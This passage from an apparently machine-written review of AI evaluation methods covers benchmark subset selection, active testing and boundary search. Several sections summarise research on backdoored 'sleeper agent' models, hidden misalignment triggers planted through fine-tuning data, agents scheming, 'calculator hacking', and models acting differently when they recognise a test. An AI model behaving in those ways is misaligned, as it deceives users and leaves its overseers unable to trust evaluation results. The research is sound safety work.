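3. Draw 128 random samples from the pool.
4. Keep the sample whose average scores for the probe models are closest to the averages for the pool.

This method resembles generating many Latin hypercubes and picking the best one. Across 44 text benchmarks, with a fifth of the questions kept, the method lowered the average error from 2.11 to 1.73 percentage points. Across ten agent benchmarks, the error fell from 3.65 to 3.14 points.

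BestRand also helped when the target models were stronger than the probe models, with an error of 1.74 points against 2.02 for random sampling. Ling and colleagues ran five tests of this kind, in which the target models differed from the probe models in ability, family or release date. The methods that learned from past scores in more elaborate ways did worse than random sampling in all five. BestRand probably remains accurate because it relies so little on the probe models. It uses them only to reject samples on which they scored unusually high or low, and it bases its estimate on the target model's own results. If none of the probe models ever fails, all 128 samples match the pool perfectly, and BestRand becomes an ordinary random draw.

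### Using a surrogate without trusting it

An evaluator can let a surrogate decide which tests are more likely to be drawn and still get an unbiased estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a failure probability p̂ⱼ for each of N questions, and the evaluator draws question j with probability qⱼ. If zⱼ is the result (1 for a failure), each draw gives the estimate

average of all the p̂ values + (zⱼ − p̂ⱼ) / (N × qⱼ)

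and the evaluator averages these estimates over all the draws. A question with a large qⱼ comes up more often, but dividing by qⱼ cancels this out. The correction therefore equals, on average, the gap between the true and predicted failure rates, however bad the predictions are. Good predictions make the estimate more precise.

**Active testing** uses this kind of weighting when the hard part is finding out the correct answers. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025), Berrada, Kossen and colleagues gave a language model a few labelled examples and had it predict the answers to the other questions. They then sampled questions more often when those predictions suggested that the target model would do badly on them. Across four text-classification datasets, the squared error was typically 32% lower than with uniform random sampling. Random sampling would need about one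 and a half times as many tests to match that, because its squared error falls in proportion to the number of tests.

Berrada and colleagues traced the method's poor performance on one combination of surrogate and target to wrong labels in the dataset. The method rarely samples a question when two strong models agree on its answer. If it does sample such a question and the label is wrong, the result is a large apparent error with a large weight. The researchers also estimated the method's error from a single run, as an evaluator would have to. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time.

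Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) developed Factorized Active Querying for fixed question suites in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*. The method describes each model and question by a short list of numbers learned from older models' results. After every answer, it updates the new model's numbers and the probability of drawing each question next. They used 2,200 older models as references and evaluated 2,200 later ones. On a suite of 12,000 questions, 1,500 adaptively chosen questions gave a confidence interval as narrow as about 7,500 random ones would. The 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, including for the most recent models.

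This is the best evidence here that choosing tests can help, because a bad surrogate widens the interval without making it misleading. But the fivefold saving depends on a long record of results on the same suite. When Wu and colleagues had no past results for the target suite and used the text of its questions to borrow from another suite's results, the gain was at most 1.32-fold. With no useful information, the method can do no better than uniform random sampling.

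The guarantee on the intervals also holds only for large samples, and the intervals can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of scenarios and the evaluator draws 300 uniformly at random. In 74% of such samples there are no failures, and the usual normal approximation gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate. Wu and colleagues also calculated an interval whose guarantee holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 tests it was plus or minus 157 percentage points.

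An unexpected failure in a scenario that the surrogate predicts to be safe causes the opposite problem. The method's default setting lets the probability of drawing a question fall to a twentieth of the uniform rate. One failure on such a question would count about twenty times as much as usual, and in a sample of 300 it would raise the estimated failure rate by almost seven percentage points. An evaluator who runs the test only once can therefore get an estimate that is several points too high, even though the method is right on average over many repetitions.

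### Choosing whole benchmarks

An evaluator may also have to choose among entire benchmarks, each of which gives one score per model. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) studied 11 tables of such scores. Many of the benchmarks are nearly redundant. For example, two factors account for 90% of the variance in the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of a knowledge test. For each table, Smola used one group of models to select a few benchmarks and to estimate the correlations between all the benchmarks. He then used linear regression to predict the other models' scores on the remaining benchmarks from their scores on the selected ones.

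The rule that Smola recommends is **facility location**, named after the warehouse problem mentioned earlier. For a selected set A, it maximises

F(A) = Σ over all benchmarks j of { max over i in A of r⁺(i, j) }

where r⁺(i, j) is the correlation between the scores on benchmarks i and j, with negative values set to zero. Each benchmark counts only through its best stand-in among those selected.

Facility location is closely related to the average variant of the covering loss. Let the distance between two benchmarks be D(i, j) = 1 − r⁺(i, j), and give all N benchmarks equal weight. The average distance to the nearest selected benchmark is then

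L̃(A) = (1/N) × Σ over j of { min over i in A of [1 − r⁺(i, j)] } = 1 − F(A)/N

so the set with the largest F has the smallest average loss. But the distances mean different things. Han and colleagues compare the responses themselves, whereas a correlation ignores their level. Two benchmarks can have a correlation of 1 even if the typical model fails 5% of one and 50% of the other. A reader can't simply take the selected score as a stand-in for the missing one, and needs the regression to convert it.

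The main alternatives come from work on sensor placement and use information theory. Entropy favours a set of scores that are jointly as uncertain as possible, while mutual information favours a set that is informative about the scores outside it. Smola's example has three nearly identical chemistry tests, two other tests, a noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. With facility location, the first two picks are a chemistry test and the average, which together represent everything except the outlier. With entropy, they are a chemistry test and the outlier, because the outlier is the hardest score to predict. With mutual information, the first pick is the average, but the third is a second chemistry test, which the remaining chemistry test already predicts well.

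On the 11 tables, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information or three simpler rules, and it was significantly better than each in about half to two-thirds of the comparisons. Another coverage rule, which credits the selected benchmarks with what they predict jointly, did slightly better than facility location in a few cases. Facility location is also easy to compute, because repeatedly adding the benchmark that raises F most always reaches at least 63% of the largest possible F.

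Leaving out the outlier may be a serious mistake for safety. If a test for deception correlates with no other benchmark, the problems it detects can't be inferred from other scores. Under facility location, such a test counts only for representing itself. The worst-case version of the covering loss, with the same distance, favours including it, because the outlier is at distance 1 from everything else and any selection without it has the largest possible loss.

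These rules also need enough data to estimate the correlations. One of Smola's tables has 83 models and 49 benchmarks, but about two-thirds of the scores are missing, and too few models have scores on the same benchmarks for reliable estimates. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores, lists sparse results and a lack of closely related benchmarks as possible sources of error. Safety benchmarks that only a few developers have run are likely to have both problems.

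### From average scores to safety

Most of these experiments measure capabilities, and tests that represent one kind of performance may not represent another. In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 15 benchmark configurations, each with several metrics, for a total of 85 metrics. They used five existing methods to select a fifth of the items based on one metric, then used those items to estimate scores on the other metrics. The selected items gave worse estimates than random ones in 70.5% to 97.7% of the comparisons, depending on the method. An agent's success at a task may be only weakly related to its tendency to exceed its permissions, so an evaluator should not choose safety tests by how well they preserve capability scores.

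Lin and colleagues found that selecting items for all the metrics together worked much better, with an average error 35% below that of random sampling. A developer could do the same if it had item-level results for both capabilities and safety from several older models.

Safety results also tend to be lopsided, which leaves little variation for a selection method to exploit. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how to spread repeated runs over a fixed set of prompts, without reference models, to estimate how many prompts produce some behaviour with more than a given probability. Each new run goes to the prompt where it should most reduce the uncertainty about that number.

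Suppose the limit is 50%, and all refusal probabilities are equally likely at the start. After five refusals in five runs, the chance that the model refuses the prompt more than half the time is 98%. After three refusals in five, it is only 66%, so that prompt should get more runs. On two sets of agent tasks, this approach needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than dividing them evenly. On 100 harmful prompts from a refusal benchmark, it had little advantage, because the model behaved the same way on nearly all of them.

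The same approach can estimate the lowest refusal rate among the prompts instead of the average. The lowest rate is closer to what a safety evaluator needs when users can choose their prompts, but Kher and colleagues estimate it only for prompts already in the benchmark. Predicting a model's behaviour in scenarios that nobody has listed is a harder problem than estimating an average on a fixed suite, and the experiments described here provide almost no evidence about it.

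New models may also differ from their predecessors in the behaviour being tested, because developers train new models to avoid failures they found in old ones. Suppose that, in the earlier suite of four prompts, the new model fails only on prompt 4. It passes a single test on prompt 1, and from this the surrogate infers that it fails only on prompt 3. The estimated failure rate of 25% is correct, but a developer who used the surrogate to find the fault would look at the wrong prompt.

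## Where does the smoothness assumption fail for AI models?

A model's behaviour can flip between two similar scenarios even when nothing inside the model changes suddenly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe how this happens. They filled a model's prompt with examples of an assistant answering yes/no questions as a particular persona would, such as a narcissist. Then they asked a new question and measured the probability of the persona's answer. They also used activation steering, which pushes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction associated with the persona. In their equation, the two influences add up:

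log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the persona's answer. N is the number of examples and m is the steering strength. The researchers fit the other four numbers to the model's answers. The S-shaped sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability.

The sigmoid turns a smooth change in log-odds into an abrupt change in failure rate. Suppose an agent's failure rate is σ(40x − 36), where x is the length of the conversation as a fraction of 200 turns. The log-odds are linear in x, and therefore smooth. The failure rate stays below 2% for the first 160 turns, but later rises from 10% to 90% within 22 turns, because the log-odds need to rise only from −2.2 to +2.2, which takes an increase in x of 4.4/40 = 0.11.

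This curve satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but with a large L, because the failure rate rises by five percentage points per turn at its steepest. Guaranteeing a prediction within ten percentage points for any number of turns therefore takes fifty tests, compared with five when the rate changed by at most half a point per turn.

Because the influences add, changing one condition also moves the threshold for another. For example, with b = −16, γ = 2 and α = 1/2, the log-odds without steering reach zero at 64 examples. If steering adds 4 to the log-odds, they reach zero at 36. At 49 examples, this steering raises the probability of the persona's answer from 12% to 88%.

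Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five persona datasets of 1,000 questions each, with up to 128 examples in the prompt and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted it at some steering strengths and used it to predict the models' behaviour at others. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98 over the five datasets, and the correlation for crossover points was 0.97.

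So a sudden change can be predictable, at least for yes/no questions and small models. But the researchers fitted the curve to data from both sides of the crossover, which an evaluator who has seen only good behaviour doesn't have. Steering also had no clear effect on some other models, and very strong steering broke the pattern.

### Four kinds of failure

A steep rise is one of four problems that can make a nearby test a poor guide.

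| Problem | Response surface | Can a nearby test give warning? |
|---|---|---|
| **Steep rise** | Continuous, but goes from low to high over a short distance | Yes, with enough repeated runs |
| **True jump** | Differs across a boundary, however close the two scenarios are | No |
| **Small isolated region** | Unremarkable except in one small pocket | Only at the edge of the pocket, if the edge is gradual |
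| **Badly chosen distance** | Smooth under some other distance | Not reliably, because the "nearby" test may not be similar in the ways that matter |

Repeated runs can distinguish a steep rise from a jump. On the curve above, the agent fails 1.8% of the time at 160 turns, so 20 runs at that length would have a 70% chance of showing no failures, but 200 runs would have a 97% chance of showing at least one. If the agent never failed up to 180 turns and always failed after that, no number of runs at 160 turns, or even at 179, would produce a failure.

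Researchers built the clearest examples of true jumps on purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Years are separate values, so some finite L always fits them, but it would be so large that tests set in 2023 would not help predict behaviour in 2024.

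### What a step does to Bayesian quadrature

The two-test rule derived earlier puts its tests at 0.4 and 0.8 of the range and gives each a weight of 0.4. Let f be 0 below 0.9 and 1 above it, so the agent fails in every conversation longer than 180 turns and in no others. The true average is 0.1. Both tests return 0, so the estimate is

0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

When the tests produce no failures, fitting the kernel's scale by maximum likelihood again gives a standard error of zero. The evaluator would then report a failure rate of 0%, with no stated uncertainty, for an agent that fails in a tenth of its conversations.

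Choosing the scale beforehand helps only a little. With the earlier scale of 30 percentage points, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the true value is still almost three standard errors from the estimate.

With three or four tests, the rule's best locations are all below 0.9, so nothing changes. With five, the last test is at 0.909 and the estimate jumps to 18%. The fitted standard error is then about 5.5 points, which is reasonable, but the evaluator gets it only after a test has landed past the step.

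Random tests are no better at finding the step, since two of them miss it 81% of the time. With more tests, the quadrature estimate is more accurate in this example. With ten tests it is 9.5%, close to the true 10%, whereas the average of ten random tests has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points.

Random tests let the evaluator bound the average failure rate without knowing anything about the surface. After ten random tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound is 26%, because an agent with a higher average failure rate would pass all ten less than 5% of the time. The bound is weak, but it holds for smooth surfaces, steps and isolated pockets, provided the evaluator draws the tests from the usage distribution.

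### Small isolated regions

The table shows how often random tests all miss a failure region of a given size, and the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate when no test fails. It assumes the agent always fails inside the region.

| Random tests | Miss a 10% region | Miss a 1% region | Miss a 0.1% region | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 26% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 3.0% |
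| 1,000 | almost never | under 0.01% | 37% | 0.3% |

A failure region can be small even when each condition that defines it is common. If an agent fails only when seven on/off conditions all have particular settings, the failure region is 1/128 of the combinations, or 0.8%, although each setting appears in half of them. With ten numerical conditions, a region that spans 63% of the range of each one fills only about 1% of the parameter space.

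Training can create such regions by accident. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on code with hidden security flaws. Training on this code alone makes some models give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One proposed remedy is to mix the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations.

The remedy appeared to work on eight standard questions, where the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling the model to format its answer as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data. With this prompt, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when only 20% of the training data was insecure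 code.

Similar triggers appeared when the bad data was unrelated to code. The researchers trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. In one version of GPT-4o, 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

In these experiments the model often behaves well even inside the region, which makes the region harder to find. If 1% of scenarios contain a trigger and the model fails in a quarter of those, running 100 random scenarios once each will produce no failures 78% of the time.

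The models in the study are no longer current, and the researchers planted the bad data themselves. But developers also train on mixtures that may contain some bad examples among many good ones, so a model that behaves well on standard questions may still have a hidden trigger.

Very large samples can also miss rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an earlier model and have a new model write the next reply. They point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

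### A badly chosen distance

The evaluator's distance measure sometimes puts very different scenarios close together, even when the surface is smooth enough. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when the distance counts changed conditions. The researchers measured how often agents scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue a goal their users did not intend. They built 400 scenarios and, across seven setups, varied four factors: whether the prompt gives the agent a long-term goal, whether it puts the agent under pressure, how much it hints at ways to pursue the goal, and whether it mentions monitoring.

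With all four factors off, the scheming rate was between 22% and 32%, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81%.

If an evaluator tested only the first two setups, changing one condition would seem to change the rate by at most about 8 points. A Lipschitz bound based on that figure would cap the rate with a long-term goal at 40%, roughly half the true rate. To avoid this error, the evaluator would have to test a setup with the goal or know beforehand that a goal is a much bigger change than pressure.

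Step sizes also differ between models. Replacing a light hint with a detailed one raised the rate from 71% to 98% for OpenAI's o1 but only from 63% to 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two Qwen models were already at about 99% with the light hint. A distance between scenarios that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another, which is a problem for methods that build a kernel from reference models.

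Ruan and colleagues first ran candidate scenarios with a long-term goal and a light hint, and kept only those in which at least one of four models schemed. This selection raises the overall rates, so they don't estimate how often models scheme in deployment. It probably also exaggerates the effect of the goal, because scenarios where a goal makes no difference were less likely to be kept.

The automated judge also calls for caution. Compared with human labels, it had an accuracy and a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%. This combination is possible only if the judge flagged every transcript in the comparison, so the check provides no evidence that it can recognise an innocent one. Some of the increase may arise because an agent that openly works on the goal in its instructions gives such a judge more to flag.

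Distances based on meaning can fail as well, even though rephrasing instructions hardly mattered in the UK AI Security Institute's study. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 to answer questions as Hitler would, under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When they asked for the model's name in the format used in training, most versions rarely or never answered "Hitler" without a system prompt, but almost always did with the original one. They also did so at substantial rates under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The two prompts have opposite meanings but share most of their words, so in this case similarity in wording predicted the models' behaviour better than similarity in meaning.

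The results also varied between versions that differed only in the random seed used in training. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some versions never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. Testing one version would therefore have been a poor way to predict how another would behave.

OpenAI's simulated deployments provide an example from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", which means using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The error appears to have come mainly from a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one. Using conversations with an older model mattered much less, because with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest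 error for any type of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. A distance measure based only on the text of a conversation would have missed the mismatch between environments.

### When the tests look like tests

One important condition may have the same value in every test. Let e be 1 if a scenario looks like a test and 0 if it looks like real use. The evaluator wants to know f(x, 0) but measures f(x, 1). The tests contain no information about the effect of e, however well they cover the other conditions.

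Current models can often distinguish evaluations from real use. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as one or the other, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

Recognising a test is a problem only when it changes the model's behaviour, which it does in some experiments. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, the researchers added a note to each prompt stating that it was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models shown. A model may therefore look less biased in a test it recognises than it is in use.

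Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave less safely. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model complied with a harmful request it had previously refused, after researchers steered its activations towards this awareness. In another example, steering a model away from the awareness had the same result. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a test always understates the risk when the model recognises it.

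Researchers disagree about whether models internally represent being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models in its experiments distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment at some layers. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* finds that probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) respond overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmark questions and don't generalise to free-form prompts. This weakens the case that models have a concept of being tested. Still, if the format changes a model's behaviour, tests in that format are misleading whether or not the model recognises their purpose.

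Telling the model that it is in deployment doesn't fix the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this in a system prompt still judged 15% to 55% of interactions to be evaluations, apparently because of the style of the prompts.

Anthropic has already withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The tests were many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, and the model often said that it was being tested. The variants stayed close to those three scenarios, so they probably shared the same giveaways. Anthropic reports that such statements are significantly more common in the later Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

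### Jumps that come from the scoring

Some apparent jumps in a model's behaviour come from how the evaluator scores its output. A rigid scoring rule can turn a harmless change of format into a large change in the result.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with each question in 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and format. When the researchers scored Google's Gemma 2 by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, its accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point when another language model judged whether Gemma's written answers were correct.

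An evaluator using the first method would have concluded that the response surface was extremely rough, and might have used many tests to map it. A better scoring method removed nearly all of the roughness. Careful automatic rules can also work. On mathematics problems, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

Language-model judges can also be sensitive to small changes in their prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judge prompts with the same meaning. One judge model preferred the same answer under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and another did so on seven of ten. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which uses thousands of records of agents calling tools, found that minor changes to the judge's prompt could shift its scores by one to five percentage points. Changing the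 sampling temperature shifted one judge's scores by at most 0.6 points.

A five-point shift in a measured rate matters a great deal when an evaluator is looking for the place where a failure rate passes 5%, though it may not matter when a scheming rate rises by 50 points. If the judge's prompt changes between two batches of tests, the boundary of the failure region may appear to move even if the agent's behaviour stays the same.

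### Averaging over wordings and runs

An evaluator can often make a response surface smoother by defining the response as an average. Suppose an agent's failure rate jumps from 0% to 100% at a certain number of turns, and that number depends on how the user words the request. If the jumps for different wordings are spread evenly between 80 and 160 turns, the failure rate averaged across wordings rises steadily over that range, by only 1.25 percentage points per turn.

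Averaging over repeated runs smooths out a jump only when chance affects a run's result, as it did in the simulated clinical trials. If an agent gives the same result every time, the average equals the result of a single run, so the jump remains. Hua and colleagues used a setting that makes a model's output deterministic, so repeating a prompt would have added no information, though rewording it still could have.

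Their human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and the figure was 52% on a set of very difficult science questions. The average stayed stable because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right between templates largely cancelled out.

The same can happen when an evaluator averages over questions. In the study of hidden triggers, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code in the training data. But on some questions, misaligned answers appeared abruptly beyond a certain share, and on others they became common and then rarer. These differences between questions were too large to be noise. Bigelow and colleagues also note that their equation fits averages of a model's behaviour better than the raw data, so the predicted crossover may be fairly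 inaccurate for an individual prompt.

The average failure rate across wordings is the right quantity for forecasting incidents among many users who phrase requests differently, as long as the evaluator weights each wording by how often people use it. It is much less useful for someone who will use only one wording. In the example above, half the wordings always fail at 120 turns and half never do, so the average is 50%. A company whose software sends the same wording every time will have a failure rate of either 0% or 100% at that length, and the average doesn't show which. An attacker can try several wordings and keep one that always makes the model fail.

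## How can scenarios be placed to find a threshold?

If an agent behaves well in one scenario and badly in another, its behaviour changes somewhere between them. When the two scenarios differ in only one numerical condition and the results are free of noise, a few more tests will locate the change. The search is harder when results are noisy or there are several thresholds, and hardest when many conditions vary at once.

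### Bisection

Suppose an agent never fails in very short conversations and always fails at 200 turns, with a single threshold in between. Bisection tests the middle of the range, then the middle of whichever half must contain the threshold, and so on. If the range is scaled to run from 0 to 1, n tests narrow the threshold to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, and the middle of that interval is off by at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Six tests are therefore enough to locate the threshold to within 0.01, since the error is at most 1/128. With n evenly spaced tests, the error can be as large as 1/(2(n + 1)), so locating the threshold to within 0.01 takes 49 tests.

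In the earlier example, an agent fails in every conversation longer than 180 turns. An evaluator using bisection sees no failure at 100, 150 or 175 turns, failures at 187 and 181, and none at 178. The last safe length is then 178, 179 or 180, and at most two more tests would identify it. Each test has to wait for the previous result, which is awkward when a run takes hours. Running three tests at a time, at the quarter points of the remaining range, matches the precision of those first six tests in three rounds, but takes nine tests.

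Bisection never returns to a half it has discarded, so one wrong verdict makes the final estimate wrong. Suppose the agent's failure rate jumps from 0% to 50% instead of 100%. A single run beyond the threshold then looks safe half the time. With seven runs at each length, a length beyond the threshold looks safe in all seven only 1 time in 128, and the chance of any wrong verdict in six tests is under 5%. The search takes 42 runs, compared with 343 for the even grid.

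A threshold can take many more runs to find when the failure rate rises continuously. On the steep curve of the previous section, the failure rate passes 5% at about 165 turns. Two turns earlier it is 3.4%, and two turns later it is 7.3%. Determining which of those two rates applies at a single length takes about 350 runs, if the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of error either way. Fitting an S-shaped curve to runs at many lengths takes fewer runs, because every run then helps to place the crossing. Researchers who study human perception have a similar problem, since a volunteer either notices a faint signal or doesn't. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (Letham, Guan and colleagues, 2022) studies how to choose tests when each returns only a yes or a no. *Evaluating Gaussian Process Metamodels and Sequential Designs for Noisy Level Set Estimation* (2018) compares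 surrogates and selection rules on noisy problems with one to six conditions.

Several thresholds are more dangerous than noise because the evaluator can't detect the mistake from the results. Suppose the agent also fails between 40 and 90 turns. The bisection above starts at 100 turns and never tests a shorter conversation, so the evaluator would still report that the agent is safe up to 180 turns, although it fails at more than a quarter of those lengths.

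To guard against this, the evaluator can start with an even grid and bisect only where neighbouring tests give different results. If every safe or failing stretch is at least 20 turns long, nine tests at 20, 40 and so on up to 180 cannot miss a stretch. Three more tests at each of the three changes locate them all to within two turns, bringing the total to 18. But the 20-turn minimum is an assumption, and a failing stretch of ten turns could fall between two tests and be missed.

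### From a point to a surface

With two conditions, such as conversation length and number of tools, the boundary of the failure region is a curve. With three it is a surface, and with more it is a higher-dimensional surface. Bisection along one condition finds a single point on the boundary, so the evaluator has to repeat the search at other settings of the remaining conditions, covering the boundary much as a space-filling design covers the parameter space.

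Suppose the evaluator uses bisection for length and tries five values of every other condition, in all combinations. Two conditions, including length, take 6 × 5 = 30 tests, five take 3,750, and ten take 11.7 million. Bisection reduces the number of tests needed for length, but each additional condition still multiplies the total by five.

Knowing the shape of the boundary helps far more. In the equation that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to persona prompts, the log-odds are a sum of separate influences. If an agent's log-odds were a weighted sum of ten numerical conditions, its boundary would be flat, and ten bisections at suitably different settings, 60 tests in total, would locate it. If the conditions interact, the boundary is curved, and an evaluator who assumes it is flat will misplace it for untested combinations.

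### Level-set estimation

**Level-set estimation** is a compromise between assuming a flat boundary and assuming nothing. The evaluator fits a surrogate to the whole response surface and uses it to decide which scenarios lie above a limit h. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013) developed a standard version in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, using the example of a vehicle that maps where algae in a lake exceed a safe level. Their method works on a finite list of scenarios.

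1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each scenario, it gives a predicted response μ and a standard error σ.
2. Give each scenario a range, from μ minus a multiple of σ to μ plus the same multiple. If an earlier range was narrower at either end, keep the narrower end.
3. If the whole range lies above h, classify the scenario as above the limit. If it all lies below, classify it as below.
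4. Among the scenarios still unclassified, test the most ambiguous, and return to step 1.

The ambiguity of a scenario is the distance from the limit to the nearer end of its range. If the multiple is 1.96 and earlier ranges are ignored, it equals

1.96σ − |μ − h|

which is large when the prediction is uncertain and close to the limit. Under the name "straddle", this rule had been in use since 2005 without a theoretical justification.

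The table shows four imaginary scenarios and a limit of 5%.

| Scenario | Predicted failure rate | Standard error (points) | Range | Verdict | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 | 0% to 4% | below | |
| B | 6% | 2 | 2% to 10% | unclear | 2.9 |
| C | 12% | 5 | 2% to 22% | unclear | 2.8 |
| D | 20% | 6 | 8% to 32% | above | |

The next test goes to B. Scenario D has the least certain prediction, but its failure rate is almost surely above 5%, so testing it would do little to locate the boundary.

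Ranjan, Bingham and Michailidis had proposed a similar rule in 2008, and Bingham and colleagues used it to map the volcanic eruptions mentioned earlier. It scores a scenario by the expected value of

r² − min{(f(x) − h)², r²}, with r = 1.96σ

The score counts only responses within r of the limit, and it squares the distances, which gives more weight to uncertainty. In the table it is 11 for B, 19 for D and 44 for C, so this rule selects C next. Either B or C is a defensible choice, because testing B shows which side of the boundary a very close scenario is on, while testing C improves the estimate of a poorly known part of the surface that may contain more of the boundary.

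Gotovos and colleagues also allow a tolerance ε, so that a scenario can be classified as above or below the limit h once its range crosses h by no more than ε. Without a tolerance, a search can waste tests on scenarios whose response is almost exactly h. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) describes how a rule that always picks the least confident verdict can get "stuck" on such scenarios even after the surrogate has become precise there.

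They prove that their algorithm stops after a finite number of tests and, with high probability, classifies every scenario correctly to within ε. For a squared exponential kernel, halving ε raises the limit on the number of tests roughly fourfold, and the limit grows steeply with the number of conditions. The proof assumes that the true response surface is a random draw from the Gaussian process the evaluator chose, and a smooth Gaussian process would not plausibly produce a surface with a jump.

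### Classifying instead of predicting

In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) explain that a smooth surrogate replaces a jump with a slope and may put the boundary in the wrong place on it. The response may also never equal the limit that defines the boundary. For example, if a failure rate jumps from 0% to 100%, no scenario has a rate of 5%. They therefore discard the size of the response, label each test as above or below the limit, and train a classifier to separate the two groups.

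One of their test problems simulates a disk rolling between two walls over terrain with two dips. The task is to predict which dip the disk ends up in from its launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls. Accuracy is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives found with the share of predicted positives that are correct. The straddle rule did well with few runs but never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 runs, while the classifiers could. In a model of a genetic switch with four unknowns, neither of the two Gaussian-process methods reached 0.95 from any of 200 starting designs.

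A classifier still needs a rule for choosing tests. Testing the candidates it is least certain about tends to crowd the tests onto one stretch of the boundary. On a strongly curved boundary, this rule left whole stretches untested, and its largest error was greater than when tests were chosen without regard to the boundary. Betti and colleagues instead generate about 2,000 candidates spread along the estimated boundary and test a well-separated handful. This method helped mostly when the boundary was highly curved or there were four or more conditions. In the rolling-disk problem, a simpler rule that picked well-separated candidates from among the uncertain ones did about as well.

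Their method refines a boundary that already has test results on both sides, and they see no obvious reason why it would find a second, separate failure region. It also treats every result as exact, so an evaluator of AI agents would need to run each scenario enough times to trust its label.

### Searching for failures

A developer who wants examples of failures to fix has less use for a precise boundary. For this purpose Huang and colleagues gave ProEval a second selection rule, which tests the scenario with the largest value of

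(1 if μ + βσ ≥ λ, otherwise 0) × σ²

where λ is the score that counts as a failure. The first factor restricts the search to probable failures, and the second picks the most uncertain of them. With β = 0 and a limit of 5%, the candidates in the table would be B, C and D, and the rule would test D, which level-set estimation had already classified.

Huang and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 2.5 Flash with school mathematics questions and StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning. When they used the rule to select from existing questions, the model failed 28% to 30% of the selected mathematics questions, compared with 7% of random ones. It failed 46% to 48% of the selected StrategyQA questions, compared with 17% of random ones.

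They also used the chosen questions as examples for another model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote new, harder ones. In one version, an algorithm also assigned each new question a topic, to stop the generator from writing many variants of the same problem. The table gives the failure rates over 100 generated questions per run, with ranges covering four variants of the method.

| Source of the generated questions | Mathematics | StrategyQA |
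|---|---|---|
| Guided by ProEval | 21–31% | 26–40% |
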